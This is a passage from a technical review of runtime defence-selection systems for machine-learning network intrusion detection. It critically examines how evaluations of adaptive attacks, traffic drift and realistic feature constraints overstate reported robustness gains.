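The cost model assumes that moving from one defence to another is free. In other moving-target systems it is not, and Viswanathan, Bose and Paruchuri (2023), in *Learning Effective Strategies for Moving Target Defense with Switching Costs*, include the price of each change in the defender's objective. Their defender chooses a configuration dₜ in each round t, such as a web application with a particular database and programming language. The reward rₜ is 0 if the attack fails and between 0 and −1 if it succeeds, depending on the damage. The defender tries to maximise

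Σₜ [rₜ − s(dₜ₋₁, dₜ)]

Here s is the cost of moving from the previous configuration to the new one. It is zero if the defender stays put.

The FPL-MTD algorithm estimates the average reward of each configuration and subtracts a random amount from each estimate. It then subtracts the switching cost from the estimate for every configuration except the current one, and deploys the configuration with the highest result. In a small share of rounds (0.7% in the experiments), it ignores the estimates and picks at random.

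Suppose the current configuration has an estimated reward of −0.30, another has −0.20, and the switching cost is 0.15. Without the random amounts, staying scores −0.30 and switching scores −0.20 − 0.15 = −0.35, so the defender stays with the worse configuration. This is short-sighted because the switching cost applies only once, while the better configuration earns 0.10 more in every round. Over ten rounds, staying would score −3.00 and switching −2.15.

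The random amounts partly correct this. In the experiments they averaged 0.1, which in this example gives the defender a 30% chance per round of moving to the better configuration and a 4% chance of moving back. If the estimates stayed fixed, the defender would switch in about 7% of rounds, compared with about 30% if there were no switching cost.

The defender is most likely to keep its current configuration at the start, when it has little evidence that any configuration is better than another. Viswanathan and colleagues warn that the system may suffer more attacks in this period, and suggest choosing at random more often until the estimates improve.

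In a test with four configurations, a rival method that computed its probabilities in advance switched about 500 times in 1,000 rounds. It did poorly because of the switching costs, even though it had access to all the rewards. With 10 to 20 configurations, it did well, and FPL-MTD roughly matched it with far less information. Frequent switching can therefore be worthwhile when there are enough good configurations to switch between.

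Viswanathan and colleagues leave intrusion detection to future work. In that setting, the delay from switching defences would depend on the hardware. A server that holds every defence in memory can send the next flow to a different model with almost no added delay. A small device might have room for only one. If loading another took 500 ms, and the selector changed its choice on half the flows, loading would add an average of 250 ms per flow. Such a device could reasonably change defences every hour, but not for every flow.

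## What happens when the attacker knows about the selector?

A fixed selector and its defences are together one larger classifier. If the selector picks defence i for flow x, the system's label is

F(x) = fᵢ(x), where i = s(x)

F always gives the same flow the same label, so it is as static as a single model. An adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works, can therefore attack F as a whole.

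Chen and colleagues criticise earlier dynamic defences for simplified assumptions about the attacker, but the attacker in their own experiments ignores the selector. Nobody appears to have published an adaptive attack on an intrusion detector that picks one defence for each flow. The best evidence comes from image classification, where researchers have spent almost a decade re-testing combined, randomised and adaptive defences.

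### Steering, shared weaknesses and repeated probing

An attacker who understands the selector can try to steer a flow to a defence that fails to detect it. The table uses the invented detection rates from the second section.

| | Defence A | Defence B | Selector's usual choice | Detected | Detected after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack a** | 90% | 40% | A | 90% | 40% |
| **Attack b** | 30% | 80% | B | 80% | 30% |

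This selector beats either defence alone when the attacker ignores it. If the attacker can steer its choice perfectly, the selector guarantees a detection rate of only 30%, compared with 40% for always using B and 60% for the best random mixture. If steering works on a share t of flows, the selector's detection rate against attack b is 0.8 − 0.5t. Its guaranteed rate therefore falls below that of the random mixture once t passes 40%, and below that of B alone once t passes 80%.

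Steering makes the attack harder, because one small change must both move the selector and fool the defence that receives the flow. *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) studies a similar problem in neural networks where a router weights the outputs of several subnetworks, called experts. It distinguishes attacks on the router, on the experts and on the whole model. *Divided We Fall* (2025), which covers the same kind of network, argues for giving every expert some weight, because if the router picks only one, a tiny change to an input near a boundary can switch it to a different expert. AMDS weights its models in this way, while DYNAMITE and SAGE pick a single defence.

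Selectors also make mistakes when no attacker is trying to mislead them, as SAGE often did on WUSTL-IIoT. An attacker would look for more flows like the ones the selector already sends to the wrong defence.

An attacker can exploit the two weaknesses described earlier without controlling the selector, either by making a change that fools every member of the portfolio or by probing repeatedly to average out the random choices.

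### Weak defences do not add up

He, Wei and colleagues (2017) asked in *Adversarial Example Defenses* whether combining several weak defences makes a strong one. They attacked three combinations with full knowledge of each and measured the distortion (the size of the change to the input) needed to succeed.

One combination used feature squeezing, which is also in SAGE's portfolio. It compared a network's outputs for the original image, a version with fewer colours and a smoothed version, and raised an alarm if they differed too much. Its designers had reported 99.7% accuracy at detecting altered handwritten digits. An attack by He and colleagues evaded it on every image they tried. The average distortion was 4.76, compared with 3.86 for fooling the network when it was given only the version with fewer colours.

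Another combination had a general classifier and several specialists, each trained on the labels that attacks most often confuse. The attacker had to make all the relevant classifiers give the same wrong label. The attack also succeeded on every image, with 81% more distortion than an undefended network required.

The last combination joined three detectors designed independently by different groups. The required distortion rose from 0.11 with no detector to 0.18 with all three, which was still too small to see. Transfer between detectors helps explain why the increase was so small, since images built to evade one detector also evaded another 18% to 96% of the time, depending on the pair.

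All three systems ran every component on every image. A selector runs only one defence, so an attacker who can predict its choice has fewer models to fool.

### Defences that hide the gradient

Many attacks follow the gradient, so a defence can appear strong simply because it makes the gradient useless. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect. Its attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially.

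One of the six randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its designers' strongest attack left accuracy at 32.8%, and they dismissed an attack on the full range of random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues optimised the change to the image against the average over those choices, and accuracy fell to 0.0%. They counted an attack as successful only if the system misclassified the image ten times out of ten, so the result did not depend on a single favourable random choice.

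Adversarial training remained effective, with 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding a gradient-hiding step reduced accuracy to 30% at the same budget, although its designers had claimed 80%. They had trained the model on a weak attack, so it did not learn to resist a strong one.

A tree-based selector such as SAGE's unintentionally hides gradients because its output stays constant over ranges of input and then jumps. An ordinary gradient attack therefore gets no information about how to change the selector's choice. Athalye and colleagues got around such components by using a smooth approximation to calculate the gradient, so a failed PGD attack on a tree-based selector would be weak evidence that attackers can't control its choice.

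They also list warning signs, such as a one-step attack that does more damage than a multi-step one. In the DYNAMITE results on WUSTL-IIoT, for example, feature squeezing scored 59.6% under FGSM, which takes one step, and 72.1% under PGD, which takes many. Every defence in that study faced the same altered flows, so PGD may have fitted its changes too closely to another model. Either way, the 72.1% does not show how feature squeezing would perform against PGD aimed directly at it. The absence of warning signs does not prove that a defence is sound either, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* for defences that add noise to a network.

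An attack that averages over the randomness can also be too weak a test. If one model is easiest to fool by raising a feature and another by lowering it, the average gradient may be close to zero, which stalls the attack even though fooling either model would lower the system's accuracy. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that the usual averaged version of PGD overestimates the robustness of random choice between models. Under an attack designed for such systems, the randomised ensembles they tested were more vulnerable than a single adversarially trained model.

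### Defences that had already passed an adaptive test

By 2020, most designers were testing their defences against adaptive attackers. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-tested thirteen recent defences and defeated all of them, mostly with simpler attacks than the designers had used.

Three of the thirteen were ensembles. In one, each network learned a different yes-or-no task, and the system compared the combined answers with each label's code. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from a reported 57% to under 5%. Another took a majority vote among three networks with different numerical precision, and its accuracy fell to 1.5%.

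The remaining ensemble used a training objective that rewarded diversity among its members. Its designers reported 48.4% accuracy, but they had given their attacks too few steps. Tramèr and colleagues changed the attack in stages:

| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different kind of attack added, then repeated | 5%, then 0% |

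No new technique was necessary, only more effort and more variety. Apollon also faced only short attacks, so its scores may be similarly optimistic.

### Defences that adapt while they run

Defences that adjust to each input are more like a selector. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-tested nine of them on images. Some modify the input to remove the attacker's change, and others adjust the model. The table gives accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 for six of the nine. The static model is the same network without the adaptive step.

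| Adaptive step | Reported | Re-tested | Static model | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer that settles into a stable state | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Clean-up guided by an attack detector | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Clean-up guided by image structure | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Change that raises the model's confidence | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Clean-up until two views of the image agree | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
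| Noise, then learned noise removal | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

All nine papers overestimated accuracy, and four of the adaptive steps made a robust static model worse. The table shows only two large gains over a static model, and one of them, at 3.7 points, is arguably not large. Both started from a model with no robustness.

The clean-up guided by an attack detector appeared to help only under the weaker of two tests. When the images were built to fool the static model alone, the adaptive system scored 56.0%, 6.7 points more than the static model. When they were built to fool the whole system, it scored 5.5 points less than the static model. The published tests of DYNAMITE and SAGE resemble the weaker test, because the altered flows were built without accounting for the selector. Their gains over a static defence could also shrink or reverse under an attack that targets the whole system.

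The results show that a lead of a few points over a static defence, like SAGE's, can disappear under a direct attack. They do not prove that selectors fail, because these nine defences repeatedly optimise something while they run, whereas a selector only chooses among finished models.

More recent work mostly confirms the pattern. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that a new image ensemble was not highly robust to a stronger adaptive attack. *CARE* (2024) found in tests on security applications that an adaptive attack can easily defeat a simple ensemble. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews the field and describes a persistent cycle in which adaptive attacks break each new defence. It names adversarial training as an exception that remains robust in tests, though only against the kind of attack used in training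 and with some loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### Would a real attacker know enough?

The most common reply is that these attackers are assumed to know more than real ones would. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders can neither obtain a deployed intrusion detector's gradients nor query it. On this view, the most practical attacks are blind changes that need no knowledge of the model. elShehaby and Matrawy cite work by Apruzzese and colleagues, who could not identify any real attacker who computes gradients.

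Failing to find such attackers is only limited evidence that they don't exist, since a successful evasion may leave no trace. Attackers could also work without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that they might try random changes and keep whichever works best. If a vendor sells the same detector to many customers, an attacker could buy a copy and study it in private.

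Still, copying a selector would be harder than copying an ordinary detector, because the attacker would need both a similar portfolio and a substitute selector that makes the same choices. Chen and colleagues publish their method and use public datasets, so an attacker could build a rough copy, but nobody has measured how often two independently trained selectors agree.

This reply also weakens the case for a selector. *A No-Defense Defense* concludes that most defences against gradient-based attacks are not worth their drawbacks in intrusion detection. Attackers who know too little to attack the selector may also know too little to carry out most of the attacks it defends against. Selection is most useful against attackers who can build strong evasive flows for some other model but know nothing about the target system.

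### Limits on queries

Operators can also limit or monitor queries. This would stop an attack that needs many queries, such as ZOO, more readily than the attacks that evaded most malware detectors in fewer than 150 queries.

Randomness makes a limit more effective. Suppose a system picks between two models with equal probability, and one gives scores 0.4 higher than the other. A single score then has a standard deviation of 0.2. An attacker wants to measure a difference of 0.06 between two versions of a flow, with a standard error of 0.02. That takes 2 × (0.2/0.02)² = 200 queries for each version, or 400 in total, while a fixed detector would reveal the difference in two. (The cost would be much lower if the attacker noticed that only two scores kept recurring and compared each model with itself.)

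Athalye and colleagues say that artificially limiting an attacker's computing power is not meaningful, and that a convincing test should allow queries. The first point is right, but queries to a live intrusion detector differ from computation because each one sends traffic that an analyst might notice. A limit on queries is reasonable if the designer states it and can enforce it.

Averaging repeated answers also fails to remove an error that is the same every time. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes a defence that consistently misdirects an attacker who relies on scores. The defence kept its performance under two adaptive attacks, one of which uses this averaging. But *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) finds that adaptive attacks can bypass even leading defences that alter a model's output, and describes adaptive attacks by outsiders as largely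 unexplored.

### Secret choices and diverse training

*Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026) provides some direct evidence that unpredictable choices slow an attacker's learning. It studies power grids, where a moving target defence changes the grid's settings to expose falsified measurements. Detection fell as the attacker collected more past measurements. It fell more slowly when the operator chose the highest-value setting from a varied set, and stayed substantially higher when the operator chose from that set at random. A selector that always picks the defence with the best predicted result resembles the highest-value policy, so some randomness might help it too.

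The benefit for classifiers appears smaller. Croce and colleagues measured 58.4% accuracy for one defence with its randomness and 56.4% with the random choices fixed. Even with the randomness, the defence did worse than the static model, which scored 59.4%. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that another randomised defence may be stronger if the attacker does not know the exact process behind it. An operator who relies on that secrecy needs a way to change the process if it leaks.

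Training an ensemble's members to differ addresses changes that fool all of them. Dbouk and Shanbhag note that earlier methods of encouraging diversity proved weak, including the one used for the ensemble that fell from 48.4% to 0%. They propose a boosting algorithm that trains an ensemble whose members are chosen at random, aiming for high robustness with limited computation. *CARE* reports that adversarially training a whole ensemble, with optimised weights for its members, can make it resist adaptive attacks. Both approaches train the defences together, while DYNAMITE and SAGE collect existing ones.

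### Adaptive feature poisoning: confusing the attacker who probes

*Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) proposes a defence designed against probing, in which an attacker sends slightly different flows and learns from the detector's labels or from indirect signs such as its response time. The defence, adaptive feature poisoning (AFP), adds random noise to the features before the detector classifies them, so the detector's response no longer corresponds exactly to the flow the attacker sent.

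AFP first records normal traffic, response times and processor use. When these signs shift suddenly, it compares recent traffic with the record and finds the features that have changed most. It then adds noise to each feature i, drawn evenly from −εᵢ to +εᵢ, where

εᵢ = ε_base + α × δᵢ

Here δᵢ is how far the feature has moved from normal, and α controls how strongly AFP responds. With invented values of 0.01 for ε_base and 0.02 for α, a feature with a deviation of 5 would get noise of up to 0.11, eleven times the base level.

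Ennaji and colleagues tested AFP on a random forest with CSE-CIC-IDS2018, using silent probing, a transfer attack and an attack that searches for the decision boundary. They emphasise the improvement in accuracy, but the detector caught a smaller share of malicious flows every time.

| Attack | Accuracy before AFP | Accuracy with AFP | Malicious flows caught before | Malicious flows caught with AFP |
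|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent probing | 85.2% | 89.1% | 18% | 3% |
| Transfer | 25.5% | 61.5% | 95% | 42% |
| Decision boundary | 17.0% | 90.0% | 10% | 1% |

Of the 1,314,720 test flows, 143,849 were malicious, so a detector that labelled every flow benign would be 89.1% accurate. AFP's accuracy under silent probing was also 89.1%. The improvement came from fewer false alarms, while missed attacks rose from about 118,000 to about 140,000.

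The transfer attack had mostly made benign flows look malicious, and the detector still caught 95% of the real attacks. With AFP, it missed more than half of them. (The paper's text gives the accuracy here as 89.1%, but its table gives 61.5%.) The boundary test had only 100 flows, and the scores before AFP imply that about ten were malicious, so 90% is again what a detector would score by labelling everything benign. With so few malicious flows, catching 1% of them is impossible.

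In a separate test, the detector reached 99.3% accuracy and caught 97% of malicious flows, the same scores it had without any attack or defence. AFP activated on only 100 flows in that test, so it could have changed accuracy by less than 0.01 percentage points. This shows that AFP does little harm when it is almost always off. The much larger changes in the table must come from a different setting, in which far more flows were altered.

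Ennaji and colleagues do not report a test against an attacker who knows about AFP. Such an attacker could average repeated answers to reduce the effect of the noise, which is as likely to raise a feature as to lower it. The attacker might also trigger AFP deliberately, since the detector caught fewer malicious flows with the noise than without it. Misleading a prober remains a plausible idea, but these experiments do not show that AFP prevents evasion.

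### What a sound test of a selector would include

A test should target the whole system, with an attacker who knows the selector, the portfolio and the training method and tries to change both the selector's choice and the label the chosen defence assigns. Attacking tree-based parts requires a smooth approximation of them or a method that works without gradients. The best static defence should face a direct attack of equal strength, because otherwise the comparison favours whichever system the attacker ignored.

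Chen and colleagues could estimate the danger of steering from results they already have. SAGE's training process records whether each defence labels each altered flow correctly. Counting a flow as detected only if every defence detects it would give the detection rate against an attacker who could steer freely. The real rate could be higher, because steering uses up some of the attacker's budget, or lower, because the attacker did not build these flows against the defences.

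If the system chooses at random, the tester should optimise each attack over many draws and report the average detection rate. Repeating the test with the random choices fixed would show how much of the protection comes from randomness. The tester also needs an attack designed for random ensembles, given Dbouk and Shanbhag's findings on averaged PGD, and should report the chance that an attacker evades detection at least once in several attempts.

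The test report should state how many queries the attacker gets and whether they reveal scores, labels or nothing. Results at several query limits would be more useful than results at one, because they would show how quickly protection declines as the attacker learns.

**The worst case beside the mean.** Suppose three attacks each evade detection on one flow in four, but on a different flow each time:

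| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow 1 | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Flow 2 | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Flow 3 | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Flow 4 | Caught | Caught | Caught |

The detection rate is 75% under every attack, so the mean is also 75%. An attacker who uses the best attack for each flow reduces it to 25%. Athalye and colleagues recommend using this per-input worst case, which is especially relevant to a selector because an attacker facing several defences has reason to use several attacks. An adaptive attack should also do at least as much damage as the ordinary attacks in the same study, but the one in the AMDS evaluation did less.

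## Would it work on a real network whose traffic and attacks keep changing?

After a detector goes into service, attackers can find new ways to disguise malicious flows, and they can use new types of intrusion that the detector might miss even undisguised. Ordinary traffic also drifts as an organisation adds services, devices and users, so the training data become less representative.

The selectors in DYNAMITE and SAGE choose a defence for each flow, but they don't learn from the flows they see. Apollon learns while it runs, but only if somebody supplies the correct labels. A selector that trains once has to handle all three kinds of change with what it learned before deployment, and success against one kind is weak evidence of success against the others. The title of a recent evaluation, *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), makes part of this point. A zero-day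 attack is one that defenders have not seen before.

### Evasion attacks missing from the selector's training

Chen and colleagues tested SAGE on unfamiliar evasion attacks by withholding up to three of the nine attacks from the selector's training. Each time, they rebuilt the best-defence labels from the remaining attacks, retrained the selector and tested it on all nine. The table compares SAGE's average macro-F1, in per cent, with that of the best static defence.

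| Withheld from training | UNSW-NB15 | WUSTL-IIoT | X-IIoTID | Edge-IIoTset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0 | 61.4 | 84.9 | 82.6 |
| CaFA | 84.1 | 57.3 | 83.7 | 79.7 |
| CaFA and AutoPGD | 84.0 | 61.7 | 83.3 | 78.0 |
| CaFA, AutoPGD and DeepFool | 79.5 | 57.8 | 80.9 | 81.4 |
| *Best static defence* | *76.2* | *59.5* | *80.3* | *79.7* |

With three attacks withheld, the averages fell by only 1.2 to 5.5 points, and Chen and colleagues conclude that SAGE generalises across attacks. But the averages still include six attacks that the selector trained on. The scores for the withheld attacks themselves are much worse. DeepFool on WUSTL-IIoT fell from 36.2% to 1.0%, and CaFA on Edge-IIoTset fell from 70.5% to 31.1%. (SAGE's main results give 40.5% for DeepFool. The 36.2% may come from the run that withheld only CaFA and AutoPGD.)

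In both cases the selector did worse than using no selector. On Edge-IIoTset, the best static defence scored 55.2% under CaFA, and choosing at random scored 41.6%. On WUSTL-IIoT, the static defence scored 2.1% under DeepFool. SAGE's large advantage over it produced nearly all of the 201% headline figure, but that advantage disappeared when the selector had not trained on DeepFool.

Averaging over nine attacks makes such failures hard to see. CaFA is only one of the nine, so the 39-point fall under it can lower the average by only 4.4 points. An attacker with a new method would presumably use it on every flow, and the relevant score would then be 31.1%.

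With three attacks withheld, SAGE's average lead over the static defence shrank from 8.8 points to 3.3 on UNSW-NB15, from 4.6 to 0.6 on X-IIoTID, and from 3.0 to under two on Edge-IIoTset. On WUSTL-IIoT, SAGE fell behind. This comparison is slightly unfair to SAGE, because Chen and colleagues chose the static defence using all nine attacks, and an operator who had only six attacks to test with might have chosen a worse one.

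Withholding AutoPGD is also a mild test, because the similar attacks PGD and BIM stayed in the training data. Withholding it lowered the average on UNSW-NB15 by only 0.1 points.

The averages don't always fall as the training data shrink. On Edge-IIoTset, withholding DeepFool as well as the other two raised the average by 3.4 points. One possible reason is that hardly any defence worked against DeepFool on that dataset, so its best-defence labels were mostly arbitrary and training on them may have made the selector worse. Another is ordinary variation between training runs, in which case a lead of two or three points is weak evidence of a real difference.

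### Selecting classifiers when the traffic changes

Researchers have also studied runtime selection in settings where no attacker is trying to evade detection. These systems choose from a portfolio of ordinary classifiers to keep detection accurate as traffic changes. A group at the Pontifical Catholic University of Paraná, in Brazil, and its collaborators have published several of them.

In *A Dynamic Machine Learning Scheme for Reliable Network-based Intrusion Detection* (2023), Viegas, de Matos and colleagues trained detectors on one minute of traffic and tested them on the next 24 minutes. The traffic came from a testbed with 100 client machines, and its characteristics changed every five minutes.

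Their system first uses an isolation forest to reject flows that look unlike the training data, and leaves those for the network operator to examine. For each remaining flow, it finds the seven most similar labelled flows. Each classifier in the portfolio then gets one vote on the new flow for each of the seven it labels correctly.

The table shows the percentage of attacks that each detector missed. Bagging trains many decision trees on random samples of the data and combines their predictions.

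| Traffic in the test | Bagging | Decision tree | Random forest | Rejection and selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| New attack: port scans | 22.2 | 45.3 | 23.1 | 0.4 |
| New attack: vulnerability scans | 68.2 | 97.3 | 92.1 | 64.2 |
| Ordinary users request new content | 25.2 | 53.2 | 22.1 | 4.5 |
| Ordinary users use new services | 28.2 | 58.2 | 21.2 | 3.2 |

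Most of these improvements are large, and the system did not achieve them by raising more false alarms. When ordinary users moved to new services, it raised false alarms on 1.3% of benign flows, compared with 2.1% to 18.3% for the others. But the "up to 33%" improvement that Viegas and colleagues highlight is over the decision tree on vulnerability scans, where their system still missed 64.2%, compared with 68.2% for plain bagging.

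The comparison also favours their system because they scored it only on the flows it accepted, and a detector can always lower its error rate by rejecting hard cases. They don't report how many flows it rejected. They do report that rejection reduced errors on vulnerability scans by up to 35%. If 35% was the average reduction, selection without rejection missed nearly all of these scans and did worse than bagging.

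*A Dynamic Network Intrusion Detection Model for Infrastructure as Code Deployed Environments* (Filho, Viegas and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to networks where scripts set up servers automatically. A new script can change the traffic overnight, long before anyone has labelled enough of the new traffic to retrain a detector.

For each new flow, one study's selector keeps only the classifiers that correctly labelled the flow's nearest neighbours. The study also used a genetic search, which repeatedly combines and mutates the best candidates, to find features that give few errors on both familiar and new traffic. On the new traffic, F1 was up to 0.31 higher than with the conventional models.

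That figure is the largest gain over any rival. The new system's accuracy averaged 79.4% across 14 attacks and five kinds of ordinary traffic, compared with 73.6% for a random forest. Nearly all of that difference comes from two of the 19 categories. Detection of password guessing against a database rose from 49% to 94%, and the share of ordinary name lookups (DNS traffic) mislabelled as attacks fell from 64% to zero. The new system detected only 1% to 7% of each of four kinds of web attack.

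The genetic search also chose the features using examples of the same services and attacks that appeared in the "new" traffic, so this traffic was not entirely new to the system. An operator would not have those examples before the traffic changed.

### Choosing among different security tools

de Oliveira, Santin and colleagues, in *A Dynamic Network-based Intrusion Detection Model for Industrial Control Systems* (2023), put three different tools in the portfolio: a firewall, a machine-learning detector and Snort, which matches traffic against signatures. Their testbed imitated an industrial control system and ran for 96 hours. The combined system averaged 89.1% accuracy over 14 attacks, while none of the tools averaged much more than 70%.

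On three attacks, though, it did much worse than Snort alone:

| Accuracy (%) | Snort | Combined system |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting (malicious code in a web page) | 90.9 | 48.0 |
| SQL injection (malicious database commands) | 81.9 | 50.9 |
| Scanner | 100 | 50 |

The data were balanced between benign and malicious flows, so a detector that gave every flow the same label would score 50%. The portfolio included a tool that worked, but the system failed to use it. SAGE often failed in the same way on WUSTL-IIoT.

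It is also doubtful how much of the 89.1% comes from selection. On one scan of the control devices, none of the three tools scored above 50%, but the combined system scored 100%. De Oliveira and colleagues say the system finds the ten most similar past flows that a tool labelled correctly and decides the label by majority vote. If the votes are the past flows' own labels, the system is a nearest-neighbour classifier and hardly needs the tools once it has its examples.

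None of these three studies included flows that an attacker had altered to evade the detector, and their results probably don't carry over to such flows. Selection by similarity assumes that a classifier that was right about similar flows will be right about the new one. But an attacker trying to evade detection tries to make a malicious flow resemble benign ones. The classifiers that were right about those benign flows labelled them benign, so the system would give the most weight to the classifiers most likely to miss the attack.

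### MIDES: choosing how to combine the answers

*MIDES* (Agate, De Paola and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that chooses between two methods of combining its classifiers' outputs. A fast decision tree, the gatekeeper, first labels each flow benign or malicious. Four classifiers then examine only the flows labelled malicious. One method combines their outputs by a weighted vote, giving each classifier more weight on the attacks it recognises well. The other uses a second-level classifier trained on the four classifiers' outputs.

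An "arbiter" gives each module a score and uses the answer of the higher one:

score = λ × expertise + (1 − λ) × confidence

Expertise is the module's F1 score in training for the kind of attack it now predicts, and confidence is 1 minus the entropy of its prediction. Agate and colleagues set λ to 0.5, so a module's score is the average of the two. If the vote has an expertise of 0.80 and a confidence of 0.90, it scores 0.85. A second-level classifier with an expertise of 0.95 and a confidence of 0.60 scores 0.775, so the arbiter would follow the vote even though the classifier has higher expertise.

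On CIC-IDS2017, the vote had a macro-F1 of 93.8%, the second-level classifier 95.6%, and the full system 98.8%. Choosing between the two modules therefore helped when the test data resembled the training data.

Agate and colleagues then trained MIDES on CIC-IDS2017 and tested it on that dataset's successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018. MIDES reached a macro-F1 of 56.2%, even though it now only had to tell benign flows from malicious ones. Two rival systems did worse, at 52.8% and 48.7%. The published accuracy and F1 scores imply that MIDES caught only about 18% of the malicious flows, with hardly any false alarms.

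In another test, which combined both datasets to imitate a sudden change, MIDES had a macro-F1 of 79.2%. By the same calculation, it caught about half of the malicious flows. Part of that data was familiar, so this average, like SAGE's, overstates performance on unfamiliar data.

Most of the detection failed when the dataset changed, even though nobody had disguised any of these flows. The arbiter could do little to correct this because it only chooses between modules trained on the old data and does not receive flows that the gatekeeper has passed as benign. Agate and colleagues note that MIDES cannot learn while it runs, and they leave online learning and evasion tests to future work.

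Retraining on newer traffic would help, but a selector like SAGE's would then need new best-defence labels as well as retrained defences.

### Could anyone send the altered flow?

The evasion experiments are unrealistic in a different way, because they change numbers in a flow record directly. A real attacker can change only the packets from which the monitoring software computes that record.

Some altered records describe connections that could not exist. For example, a flow with 10 packets and 5,000 bytes has an average packet size of 500 bytes. An evasion attack might change these three features to 11, 4,900 and 520. Each change is small, but 11 packets totalling 4,900 bytes average about 445 bytes, not 520. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) gives a similar example and acknowledges that its five attacks do not enforce this kind of consistency.

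An attacker may also be able to send the altered flow but no longer achieve anything with it. For example, a flood slowed to an ordinary visitor's rate will not knock a server offline. Ennaji and colleagues point out that many features have a meaning in the network protocol, so changing them carelessly can break the connection.

For these reasons, *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) warns that unrestricted changes to features can overstate the practical risk. It also argues that researchers should specify which features an attacker can change directly, which only indirectly, and which not at all.

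*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* alters only 42 features in its evaluation, such as the number, size and timing of outgoing packets, because an attacker controls what its own machine sends and when, but not how the victim responds.

It also converts its budgets into real quantities, which few papers do. The features are on a logarithmic scale, so a budget of ε multiplies a feature (plus one) by up to exp(εσ), where σ is that feature's standard deviation on the log scale. At ε = 0.05 the median factor is 1.18, so a flow of 1,000 packets could grow to about 1,180. At the largest budget, 0.5, the median factor is 1.18 to the tenth power, or about 5, so the same flow could exceed 5,000 packets. An attacker could often send that many, but the change would no longer be small.

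One of its attacks needs no gradients, so it would suit a test of SAGE's tree-based selector. The attack reads the thresholds at which the trees split, tries values just below and just above each threshold within the budget, and keeps whichever lowers the attack score most.

Atif and Ali use a simpler restriction. They move each malicious flow towards the average benign flow and correct impossible values, such as negative byte counts and fractions of a packet. They caution that the resulting flow may still be impossible to send. They leave benign traffic unaltered, as it would be on a real network, and keep it in the test to measure false alarms.

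Of the nine attacks in the SAGE study, CaFA comes closest to meeting these standards, because it tries to keep an altered record consistent. It is also one of the attacks where selection helped most, with SAGE beating the best static defence on all four datasets by an average of about nine points. But the result on Edge-IIoTset shows that this advantage can depend heavily on having CaFA in the training data.

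### What the datasets leave out

The defence-selection experiments all use recorded or staged traffic, and some of the standard datasets have known faults. Agate and colleagues cite an analysis of KDD Cup 99, the source of NSL-KDD, which found that 75% to 78% of its records were duplicates, so a model could be tested on records it was trained on. NSL-KDD removed the duplicates but kept the dated attacks. CIC-IDS2017 also has corrected versions, and scores on these are not directly comparable with scores on the original.

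Staged traffic is also simpler than real traffic. CIC-IDS2017 has only 12 victim machines, and its five days of traffic are too short to test how a detector performs over a year as software, staff and habits change.

The usual random split of the data hides even the changes that a recording contains. Agate and colleagues merged all the recording sessions, then randomly assigned 80% of the flows to training and 20% to testing. Flows from one attack session would normally appear in both parts, so the test mainly measures whether a detector recognises more of an attack it has already seen. This probably explains much of the gap between 98.8% on one dataset and 56.2% on the next. Training on earlier days and testing on later ones would better indicate performance in use.

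Staged data also come with correct labels, which traffic on a working network lacks. Viegas and colleagues estimate that updating a detector often takes days or weeks, mainly because it requires building a new training set.

### Two more false alarms per hundred flows

Malicious flows are also far more common in many test sets than on a real network, which makes false alarms seem less of a problem than they would be in practice. Suppose a network carries a million benign flows and 100 malicious ones a day. A new defence that raises the detection rate from 80% to 90%, but adds two false alarms for every hundred benign flows, would catch 10 more malicious flows a day and produce 20,000 more false alarms.

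| | Old defence | New defence |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 3% |
| Macro-F1 on a test set of 1,000 benign and 1,000 malicious flows | 89.4% | 93.5% |
| Malicious flows caught per day | 80 | 90 |
| False alarms per day | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 0.8% | 0.3% |

The new defence scores four points higher in macro-F1 on the balanced test set, a larger gap than SAGE's lead over the static defence on two of its four datasets. On the network, it catches ten more malicious flows a day but raises 20,000 more false alarms, or 2,000 for each extra catch. If an analyst needed one minute per alert, checking the extra alerts would take about 333 hours a day, which would require more than 40 people on eight-hour shifts.

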